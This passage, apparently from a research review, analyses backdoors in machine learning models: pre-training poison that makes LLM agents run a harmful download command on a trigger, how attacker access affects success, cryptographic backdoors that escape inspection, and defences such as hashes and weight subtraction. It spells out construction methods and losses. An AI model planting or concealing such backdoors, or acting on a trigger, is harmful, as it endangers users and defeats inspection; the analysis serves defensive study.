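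The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, is harder to interpret because the researchers tested them on different tasks, which probably explain some of it. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, for which downloading and running a program is a natural step. The prompts with the rare string were for unrelated jobs, such as checking when files had changed, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing.

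The reported controls also leave it uncertain how precise the ordinary trigger is. Clean models never issued the command, and the poisoned agents never did so on a standard set of ordinary command-line requests. But the controls don't include setup requests without the special path, so we can't tell whether those would also set off the command. If they did, the backdoor would be easier to discover.

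### Why stating a rule worked better than showing it

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. In the largest model, the attack with the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the poison used declarations and 3.2% when it used demonstrations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

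The likely reason is that a demonstration teaches the model how to reply in a particular kind of conversation. Post-training teaches this too, so its thousands of clean conversations replace the poisoned pattern. A declaration teaches something closer to knowledge about computer systems. Clean examples show the agent how to use commands, but none of them contradicts the false fact, so the agent can still act on it.

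The timing fits this account. Before post-training, the 4-billion-parameter models with declarations issued the command on an average of 30.2% of the ordinary-trigger prompts, and one of the three did so on only 1.3%. After the first round of clean fine-tuning, the average rose to 92.0%. The fine-tuning taught the models to respond as agents, which let them act on the declarations. A developer who tested a model only before post-training could have missed the backdoor.

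The later stages changed little, and reinforcement learning left the average at 92.7%. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports a different case, in which harmless reinforcement learning strengthened a backdoor that had almost never fired before. The researchers planted that backdoor during fine-tuning, but they argue that one planted during pre-training would behave the same way.

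The knowledge explanation is still a hypothesis. The declarations also came in a wider range of styles and didn't depend on guessing a chat template, and either difference could have contributed. Demonstrations are not always weak. The gibberish payload in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* came from imitation chats and survived alignment well, though it required the model to learn much less.

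### Why 250 documents is not a general price

The poison for the harmful command came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. The gibberish attack succeeds if the model outputs almost any random tokens, whereas the command needs the right address in the right form. The agent also has to produce the command in a chat format the attacker never saw, and the behaviour has to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish in the raw models, before post-training or an unfamiliar chat format could interfere.

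Anthropic gives the same caveat about the 250-document result. It describes the payload as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Hu and colleagues tested the smaller budget of 250 poisoned documents, and the agents never issued the command at any of the three sizes. This doesn't cleanly refute the earlier result, because their documents were much shorter, about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the earlier experiment. Their 250 documents held only about 50,000 tokens in total, less than a third of the amount that had failed to produce even gibberish.

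The fairer comparison is with 2,500 of their documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is roughly the amount of text that reliably produced gibberish. In the reported results, that budget produced almost no harmful commands. With the rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command 0.07% of the time on a single try, and at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. The two smaller models issued it on at most 0.1% of prompts, even with 32 tries. The researchers did not report this budget for the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the combination most likely to have worked.

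These runs also don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents determines how often the harmful command attack succeeds. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, success over 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents was the same for all three, but the larger models read more clean text, so the share fell from 0.07% to 0.01%. Neither the number nor the share would explain why the middle model had the highest rate. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs varied enough that this peak may be chance.

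How much text an attacker must place depends on whether poisoning takes a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the corpus. If the number matters, 100 million tokens might be enough for a model trained on 15 trillion, which is less than 0.001% of the corpus. But if the attacker needs 0.1% of the corpus, they would have to place 15 billion tokens, 150 times as many.

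## When only the attacker's access is varied, how large is the gap?

Most papers on backdoors study one kind of attacker, and their success rates can't be compared directly. For example, Hu and colleagues poisoned pre-training data and reached 92.7% with their largest agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, fine-tuned a backdoor into a clean public model and reached 55.6%. The first figure is for a 4-billion-parameter language model that issues a harmful command, and the second is for a 0.6-billion-parameter image model that detects a banana that isn't there. The 92.7% also allows 32 tries per prompt. With a single try, Hu and colleagues' rate was 50.9%, slightly below the 55.6% from fine-tuning.

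To measure how much access helps an attacker, researchers have to keep the payload, model and measure the same and change only what the attacker can see or control. Few studies come close to this, and the most direct comparisons are of image models from 2021 and 2023.

### Having the pre-training data

*BadEncoder*, by Jia and colleagues, compares a provider who has the pre-training images with an outsider who has only the clean encoder and some substitute images. The attack resembles the one that ties a trigger to a fixed vector in BERT, but it uses the vector of a real picture as the target, so the attacker can choose the label.

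Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call every triggered picture a truck. They find a reference picture $r$ of a truck online. Write $E$ for the public encoder, $E'$ for the altered copy, $x$ for a substitute picture, $x_t$ for the same picture with the trigger, and $s$ for cosine similarity. Leaving out the weighting factors, the attacker minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over the substitute pictures:

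$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = -\,s(E'(x),\, E(x))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}} = -\,s(E'(x_t),\, E'(r)) \;-\; s(E'(r),\, E(r))$$

The clean loss keeps the vectors of ordinary pictures where they were. The first part of the backdoor loss gives every triggered picture nearly the same vector as the reference picture of a truck, and the second part keeps the reference picture's vector in place. The user later trains a classifier on the encoder's vectors. If the classifier labels the reference picture "truck", it will probably label triggered pictures "truck" too. When Jia and colleagues left out the second part of the backdoor loss, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 59.2%.

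The provider and the outsider differ only in where they get $x$. In the main experiments, the encoder was trained on 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate on three downstream tasks.

| Attacker's pictures | Traffic signs | House numbers | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pre-training pictures | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 of the pre-training pictures | 98.2% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
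| 10,000 new pictures from the same collection | 97.5% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 photographs of food | 93.3% | 84.8% | 98.2% |

The outsider did almost as well with new pictures from the same collection as a provider did with the same number of original pictures. When the outsider used photographs of food instead, the rate fell by about 1, 5 and 14 percentage points. In all of these tests, accuracy on clean pictures was at most one percentage point lower than with an unaltered encoder.

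The loss on house numbers is larger than it looks because a classifier built on the unaltered encoder already labelled 37.5% of the pictures with the trigger as the target digit, one, which is the most common in the collection. Of the remaining pictures, the attack worked on about 97% when the attacker used the original pictures and about 76% when the attacker used food pictures, a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

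Jia and colleagues found that the attack worked well once the attacker had about 20% as many pictures as the pre-training set. Needing that share would be a serious obstacle to attacking a large model, but the number of pictures needed doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the pre-training set. They also attacked CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs that the researchers could not obtain. They used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures instead, one for every 8,000 of those pairs, and achieved success rates above 99% on all three tasks with trained classifiers.

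The choice of reference picture affected the success rate far more than the source of the other pictures did. In one test, three different trucks used as the reference gave success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The last two rates were low because the user's classifier mislabelled those trucks. The main results assume that the classifier labels the reference picture correctly, which neither the provider nor the outsider can check before release, but using all three trucks together still gave a success rate of 99.2%.

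*BadEncoder* shows fairly clearly how much having the pre-training data helps an attacker, but it doesn't measure how much running the training would help. Both attackers start from the same finished encoder and alter it in the same way, whereas a real provider could also have changed the original training. The simulated users also kept the encoder's weights fixed, so these experiments don't test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

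### Poisoning from the start or afterwards

Liu and colleagues did vary when the poison is introduced. Their downstream task was object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it. The attack was meant to make the model draw a false box labelled "banana" around the trigger.

The trigger is an unrelated picture, such as a cartoon character, redrawn in the colours and textures of bananas. The attacker places it alone on a white background and labels the result "banana", so the model learns to connect the label with the trigger instead of the whole scene. In one test, the success rate was 88.2% with the white background and 20.4% when the researchers pasted the trigger onto ordinary photographs instead.

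In the first version of the attack, they added 1,300 of these images to ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 model from scratch. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, about as many images as ImageNet has for a typical category. A simulated user then built a detector on top of the model, using COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The false bananas appeared 99.0% of the time.

The researchers did not have the resources to train the larger ViTAEv2 models from scratch, so they downloaded clean versions and fine-tuned them on a small poisoned dataset. On the same detection task, the attack succeeded 52.9% of the time against the 0.1-billion-parameter version and 55.6% of the time against the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Poisoning during fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by four points for the smaller ViTAEv2, compared with less than one point for the ResNet-50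 poisoned from the start.

The gap of about 45 points reflects more than access, because the architecture also changed and the share of poisoned data fell from 0.1% to 0.02%. The researchers also froze the first layers of the ViTAEv2 models during fine-tuning to protect clean accuracy. Image networks tend to process textures in those layers, and this trigger depends on textures, so freezing them may have put the late attacker at an unnecessary disadvantage.

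Another experiment in the same paper is a closer match. The researchers fine-tuned Google's public ResNet-50 encoder with 1,300 trigger images, and the attack reached 37.6% on COCO. The architecture, the number of poisoned images and the target are the same as in the attack that reached 99.0%, and the gap is even larger, at 61 points. But Google's encoder had learned without labels, so the attacker couldn't label the trigger "banana" and instead had to move the trigger's vector towards those of 40 banana pictures. Liu and colleagues consider this harder, so some of the gap is probably due to the missing labels.

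The design of the attack mattered at least as much as the access. Seven older attacks that also poisoned the model from the start reached at most 6.9% on COCO, compared with 37.6% for the new attack on a finished encoder. *BadEncoder*, which had done well at classification, reached only 0.4% when Liu and colleagues applied it to Google's encoder.

Planting the backdoor early did not make it permanent either. In the main tests, the user trained only the detector and left the poisoned model unchanged. When the user also fine-tuned the model's later layers, the early backdoor's success rate in a test on ImageNet fell from 88.2% to below 20% after six passes over the data. The paper reports no such test for the late backdoors, so we can't tell from it whether early ones last longer.

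### Access that an attacker assumed but did not use

A paper can also describe an attacker with more access than its experiment required. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes its attacker as a service provider who trains and publishes a language model and knows its architecture, training data and settings. In the experiment, the researchers downloaded BERT from Hugging Face and trained it further on altered Wikipedia sentences. They inserted a rare string such as "cf" into each sentence and replaced the word BERT should have predicted with a random one. An attacker who downloads a public model and republishes it could have done all of this.

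One of the assumptions may still have helped, because the altered text came from BERT's original training data, as in Shen and colleagues' attack.

Chen and colleagues also measured the attack by how far the trigger lowered the model's score relative to a clean model, not by its success rate. On film reviews, the score fell from 92.2 to 51.3, a relative drop of 44%. Guessing between the two possible labels would score about 50, so the trigger destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to classify reviews. Reading the 44% as a success rate would wrongly suggest that the attack mostly failed.

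*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts attackers who alter an image encoder directly with attackers who can only poison its data. Its own attack, which starts from a clean encoder, averaged 99.1%, compared with the 61.9% and 84.6% it cites for two earlier data-only attacks. This suggests that editing the finished model adds 14 to 37 points, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues' figures suggest. But the gap is better evidence of progress in attack design than of the effect of access, because the triggers, datasets and pre-training methods all differ, and the designers of the newer attack could learn from the earlier results.

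### Language models

The closest recent comparison in language models is *Malice in Agentland*, which used the same payload, leaking a user's data, with several kinds of attacker access. In the first, the attacker supplies poisoned training examples directly. In another, the attacker controls only one tool, whose output contains an instruction to leak the data. A larger "teacher" agent obeys this instruction while generating training examples, and a smaller agent then learns from them.

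The researchers tested both routes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same customer-service tasks and 200 poisoned examples. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with direct access and 100% through the tool. The 100% figure needs some adjustment because its trigger is itself an instruction to leak data, and that instruction alone worked 17% of the time. Even so, losing direct access to the dataset did not measurably reduce the attacker's success rate.

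However, two rates so close to 100% can't reveal much of a gap. A better test would use barely enough poisoned examples for the attack to work. With direct access, the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 poisoned examples and 97% of the time with 100. The reported tool attack used 200, so it might need more examples than the direct attack and still have a similar success rate here. The test of the third entry point, a base model that already has the backdoor, used much more poisoned data and different tasks. None of the three attacks poisoned the pre-training data.

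A malicious developer, unlike someone who posts documents on the web, can also decide how to arrange the poison during training. In its experiments on switching Pythia to German, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* varied how many batches contained poison and how much of each batch was poisoned. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, but packing many into each batch made the attack less efficient, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Web documents would normally be scattered thinly anyway, so an attacker who posts them probably loses little by not controlling the arrangement.

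Knowing the downstream data can matter more. In Zhan and colleagues' tests on coding agents, partial overlap with the developer's data helped the attacker considerably. But Kurita and colleagues' best attack worked as well with public film reviews as with the user's own dataset. The value of this access therefore depends on the task and on how closely public data resembles the user's.

No published study of a large language model appears to have made the most important comparison, which is to plant the same backdoor both during pre-training and by fine-tuning the finished model, with everything else held the same. Souly and colleagues used the switch to German at both stages, but in different models. They also point out that the best-known evidence that larger models retain backdoors better, from *Sleeper Agents*, does not come from poisoned pre-training. Hu and colleagues add that many developers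 now use a mid-training phase, in which a model is trained on more high-quality data after the main part of pre-training, and that nobody knows whether poison persists differently there.

Hu and colleagues already have most of what such an experiment needs, because they trained clean versions of their models for comparison. They could fine-tune a clean 4-billion-parameter model on the same poisoned documents, put it through the same post-training, and count how often it issues the harmful command. Repeating this with fewer documents would show how much text each attacker needs to reach the same success rate, which is more useful than a comparison at one budget.

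| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, images | Encoder, method, 10,000 pictures | Original pictures or new ones from the same collection | 0.1 to 0.7 points lower with new ones |
| Jia and colleagues, images | Encoder, method, 10,000 pictures | Original pictures or photographs of food | 1 to 14 points lower with food |
| Liu and colleagues, images | Target, trigger design, detection task | Poison from the start or by fine-tuning, but also architecture and amount of poison | 99% from the start, 53% to 56% by fine-tuning |
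| Liu and colleagues, images | ResNet-50, 1,300 poisoned images, target, detection task | Poison from the start or by fine-tuning, but also whether the model learned from labels | 99% from the start, 38% by fine-tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues, images | General type of model | Altering the encoder or only its data, but also trigger, datasets and pre-training method | 99% when altering the encoder, 62% and 85% with data alone |
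| *Malice in Agentland*, language | Model, tasks, payload, 200 poisoned examples | Control of the dataset or of one tool, but also the trigger | 99.7% with the dataset, 100% with the tool |
| Zhan and colleagues, language | Model size, payload | Attacker's data overlaps with the developer's or not | 49% with overlap, 8% without, after clean fine-tuning |
| No matched study found, large language models | Would need the same model, payload, documents and post-training | Poison during pre-training or by fine-tuning the finished model | Unknown |

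## Can a backdoor be made that no inspection can find, and who could make it?

A careful user inspects a model before relying on it, by testing its answers or examining its weights. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that provably escape such inspection if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Most of these designs apply only to unusual networks. The designs also differ in the access they require, which helps show which of the four attackers could hide such a backdoor.

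### A guessing game

Cryptographers define undetectability through a game. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either makes a model honestly or makes a backdoored one. A detector, which is a computer program, examines the model and guesses which it is. The detector's designer may know the attacker's whole method, but not the attacker's secret key. The detector's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = |\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,|$$

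A detector's advantage is 0 if it guesses at random, 0.5 if it is right 75% of the time, and 1 if it is always right.

In the black-box version of the game, the detector can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while in the white-box version it receives the architecture and every weight. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient detector shrinks towards zero as the problem gets larger. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. This definition describes a trend, so it gives no figure for a particular model. Whether a backdoor meets the definition also depends on what the referee counts as an honest model.

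*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formalised both versions and built backdoors for each. The black-box one uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to a classifier and treats part of each input, such as the least significant bits of a picture, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's output.

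An attacker can backdoor any classifier, without training data, by adding a checker that recognizes inputs signed with a private key, so someone who republishes a public model could do it. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, even if it can read the weights. But someone who reads the weights may notice the checker, so the backdoor is undetectable only to inspectors who can query the classifier but not see its weights.

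Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that its gradient is zero for every loss. Gradient descent then never changes the network, so the backdoor survives any amount of fine-tuning. A hospital that tried to fine-tune the network would probably notice, though, because the fine-tuning would have no effect.

### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

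For the white-box game, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simple kind of network called random Fourier features. It classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

The developer draws the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$.

The attacker chooses a secret vector $v$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot v$ is close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding $v$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if $g_i \cdot x + b_i = 0.1$, the cosine is 0.81. If $g_i \cdot v = 3.5$, the sum becomes 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. The classifier's answer reverses because every term does, whatever output weights training produced.

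Honestly generated vectors form a round cloud, while the attacker's lie in thin parallel slices perpendicular to $v$. Anyone who knew $v$ would see the slices immediately. For anyone else, telling the two kinds of vectors apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard.

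The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A client could supply the training data and demand proof that the provider carried out every training step correctly, and still receive a backdoored model unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of fixed random features. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for another one-layer network, but left open whether such a backdoor could survive the training of a deep network, which normally changes every layer. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can also recover the key, $v$, by subtracting one from the other.

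In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the attack with two standard Python libraries, which shows that it takes no special cryptographic software. They found no difference from clean models in their statistical tests, but these few tests add little to the case for undetectability, which depends on the difficulty of the lattice problems.

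A more basic problem with this backdoor is that, though hidden, it gives its owner no power that other people lack. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well as the attacker's.

### Deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks by using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is unreadable. It also adapts the method to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text. However, the proof assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for real models, so an obfuscated model would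 stand out today.

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor that even a detector with unlimited computing power would usually miss. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. The attacker first picks a secret vector $z$ of ones and minus ones, then draws each row of the matrix at random from those whose inner product with $z$ is almost zero. If $z = (1, 1, -1)$, for instance, the row $(0.9, -0.3, 0.6)$ qualifies, because $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.6 = 0$. The attacker can then add $z$ to any input to get a different input with almost the same output, whereas the usual backdoor trigger changes the output.

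Random matrices drawn by an honest developer almost always have such vectors too, but finding one for a given matrix is as hard as the lattice problems. A malicious developer who chooses $z$ first produces weights with nearly the same distribution as an honest developer's, but knows $z$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a detector's advantage in telling the two distributions apart is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, or 0.1 when 10,000 inputs ($n$) are compressed to 100 numbers ($m$).

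An attacker who republishes a finished model can't use this method on it, because its first layer is already fixed and they would have to solve the same hard problem as everyone else. They could replace that layer, but would then have to retrain the layers after it. The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much. It doesn't cover ordinary language models, because training changes their first layer.

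### Starting from a trained classifier

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack much closer to the republishing attacker's situation. The attack, Sparse Backdoor, starts from an already trained image classifier and changes only the final layers, which turn an image's features into a score for each label.

The attacker picks a secret direction $s$ among the features and finds a faint pattern that, added to any picture, moves its features along $s$. A column of weights $w_j$ computes each score. The attacker changes it to

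$$\tilde{w}_j = w_j + \eta_j + \xi_j s$$

where $\eta_j$ is random noise spread over all the weights in the column and $\xi_j$ is a random number. The target label gets the largest $\xi_j$, so its score rises most when the pattern is present. An ordinary picture has little component along $s$, so its scores should barely change.

The noise hides the signal. The proof compares the backdoored model with a reference model whose columns are $w_j + \eta_j$, the original columns plus noise. To tell the two models apart, a detector has to determine whether a set of random vectors varies equally in all directions or slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Statisticians call this problem Sparse PCA detection and believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it when the extra variation is small enough.

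The table gives accuracy on clean pictures for all three versions of each model, and the attack success rate, averaged over ten runs.

| Pictures and model | Original | Noise only | Backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects, small ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 objects, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 objects, ViT | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
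| House numbers, small ConvNet | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers, ViT | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs, small ConvNet | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Traffic signs, ViT | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The headline success rate of over 93% holds only for CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, the success rate also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points. Fine-tuning the final layers on a few hundred clean pictures left the attack working over 99% of the time for two of the models on CIFAR-10, but reduced its success rate on house numbers to 3.1% for ResNet-18.

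### What a defender with the original learns

The proof holds even if the defender has the original weights. Subtracting $w_j$ from every column leaves either pure noise or noise plus the signal, and telling these apart is still Sparse PCA detection. But the proof assumes that the honest model has noise added too. Real developers don't publish noisy copies of their models, so any difference from the official file shows that somebody altered the copy. The theorem rules out only an efficient way for the defender to tell whether the alteration is a backdoor.

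In the experiments, the defender could often also tell a backdoored model from one with only added noise. Adding only noise to the ResNet-18 for house numbers changed its answers on 0.15% of pictures. The backdoored version lost 9.1 points of accuracy, so it must have changed at least 9.1% of the answers. A few hundred test pictures would usually be enough to tell the two apart. This test would be much harder on the ViT for CIFAR-10, whose backdoored version lost only 0.2 points.

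The signal was also far too strong for the theorem to protect it. Let $\theta$ be the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise, $d$ the number of weights in a column, $k$ the number of coordinates in the secret direction and $t$ the number of altered columns. The theorem requires $\theta$ to become small, as $d$ grows, compared with

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}$$

For ResNet-18 with ten labels, $d = 512$, $k = 22$ and $t = 10$, which gives a threshold of about 17. Choudhary and colleagues report values of $\theta$ starting at about 9,200 for this architecture. They argue that these values are compatible with the theorem because $\theta$ did not grow faster than $k$ across their three architectures. But the theorem describes a limit, and three architectures can't show how $\theta$ behaves in that limit. At the sizes they tested, $\theta$ was hundreds of times the threshold.

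Subtracting the original should expose a signal this strong. In a typical altered column, the squared length of the noise is about 512 times the noise variance, and that of the signal is about 9,200 times the noise variance. Roughly 95% of the total change would lie along a single direction, compared with about 13% along the strongest direction of pure noise. A standard matrix calculation finds that direction in well under a second. Choudhary and colleagues used the same calculation to recover the secret direction in their own models, but they subtracted the noisy reference instead of the original.

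To reach the threshold, the attacker would have to make the signal at least 23 times smaller relative to the noise, and no reported experiment shows that the attack still works at that strength. A defender without the original can't do the subtraction, and three existing detection tools did little better than chance on these models, with an average advantage of 0.12. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that the backdoor is hard to find for someone who has only the altered file, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

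### Whether the hard problems are still hard

All of these proofs assume that some problem has no efficient solution. A faster algorithm for that problem would not necessarily break the proof, because it could be faster than exponential and still much too slow to count as efficient. Choudhary and colleagues note that such algorithms already exist for Sparse PCA.

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme as a result, but the attack still takes exponential time. HAWK also relies on a more specialised problem than the ones in these proofs.

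The attack on HAWK therefore does not refute the assumptions behind the backdoors. But Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December 2026 that they had restricted access to their recent cryptographic findings, so outsiders can't rule out that an unpublished result refutes those assumptions.

If someone found an efficient way to solve the lattice problems, the proof for random Fourier features would fail. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain undetectable, because the proof of its undetectability does not assume that any problem is hard to solve. But other people might then be able to find vectors that work as well as $z$, so the owner might no longer be the only one who could use the backdoor.

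### Why poisoned examples can't install an unlearnable rule

None of these constructions works by poisoning data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason why a data poisoner can't expect the same protection. The argument concerns the rule $V$ that decides which inputs are triggers, where $V(x) = 1$ if $x$ is a trigger and $V(x) = 0$ if it isn't. Suppose that the attacker installs the rule by running a training procedure $T$ on a sample $S$ of inputs, each labelled with its value of $V$, and that nothing else in the training depends on $V$.

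By Kaneko's lemma, $T$ must then be a method for learning $V$. $T$ uses no information about the rule beyond the labelled sample, so someone who doesn't know the rule but has a labelled sample like the attacker's can run $T$ on it to get a backdoored model. They can then predict whether a new input $x$ is a trigger by giving it to this model and checking whether the payload appears. This method is efficient because the attacker's own training was efficient.

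The predictions are exactly as accurate as the backdoor. If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers, fires wrongly on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, and a share $p$ of all inputs are triggers, then the share of wrong predictions is

$$\varepsilon_1\, p + \varepsilon_0\,(1-p)$$

For example, if $\varepsilon_1 = 5\%$, $\varepsilon_0 = 1\%$ and $p = 20\%$, then 1.8% of the predictions are wrong. The overall error rate cannot exceed the larger of the two error rates, which completes the proof.

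If poisoning can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it. Poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples, such as a secure code based on a secret key. Keeping the key secret doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on the same amount of data reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both the backdoored models and the defenders stayed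 at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

The lemma is of limited help to a defender. A hospital with a suspicious model normally has no labelled triggers, let alone thousands. Kaneko obtained usable ones with an existing trigger-finding tool when the rule was fairly simple, but this mostly failed when a trigger had to contain ten separate strings. The lemma also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. A poisoned model could pass every practical inspection without contradicting the lemma.

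It also covers only rules that enter through labels. An attacker might instead use a secret key to craft the poisoned inputs, or describe the rule in prose, as the declarations in Hu and colleagues' experiments did. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic protection in either way.

### Who can write the weights

An attacker who edits weights directly doesn't have to teach the model anything, so the lemma doesn't limit them. Draguns and colleagues (2024), whom Kaneko cites, built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. An attacker who chooses a network's fixed random features is also writing weights, because training never changes those features.

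| Construction | What the attacker must control | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checker (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The finished model's structure and weights | Republishing attacker or malicious developer |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The random numbers drawn before training | Malicious developer |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | The model before its developer obfuscates it | Malicious developer |
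| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | The first layer, before the others are trained | Malicious developer |
| Sparse Backdoor (Choudhary and colleagues) | The final layers of a trained classifier | Republishing attacker or malicious developer |

An attacker needs to be able to write the model's weights to hide a backdoor with a mathematical guarantee, and supplying pre-training data is not enough. The table has two entries for an attacker who republishes the model, even though that attacker has no part in pre-training, and none for one who poisons the pre-training data.

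Unlike an attacker who republishes someone else's model, a malicious developer chooses the architecture and the random numbers, so they can build the secret in before training starts. They also publish the only official version of the model, so a defender may have no clean copy to compare it with.

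## How much does it help a defender to hold the original model?

When an attacker republishes an altered checkpoint, anyone can compare it with the clean original, which is still online. This isn't possible when an attacker poisons the pre-training data, because no clean version exists. How much the comparison helps depends on whether the republished model is supposed to be identical to the original or is openly a fine-tuned version.

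### When the copy should be identical

A hospital that wants the developer's own model can check a file by comparing its checksum, or hash, with the published one, without analysing any weights. The published hash must come from the developer, because someone who uploads an altered model can post a matching hash beside it. A digital signature makes this easier because the developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the developer's public key, wherever the file came from.

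A blog post by the security company AISLE, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration that put a model that produced false statements on a public hub, where it looked just like the original. Comparing its hashes with the original's would have exposed it at once. The check should cover every file, not only the weights, because an attacker can put malware in model files or their metadata that runs when the model is loaded, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out.

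A hash shows only whether two files are the same. Every honest fine-tune and every compressed version has a different hash from the original. A hospital that needs a smaller model can verify the official file and compress it itself. If it wants a model that somebody else fine-tuned, it has to find out what the fine-tuning changed.

### Three things to compare

The most direct method is to subtract the original's weights from the suspect's. Suppose one small weight matrix looks like this in the two models:

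$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.8\\ -0.1 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{suspect}} - \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.2\\ -0.1 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.6\\ 0 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

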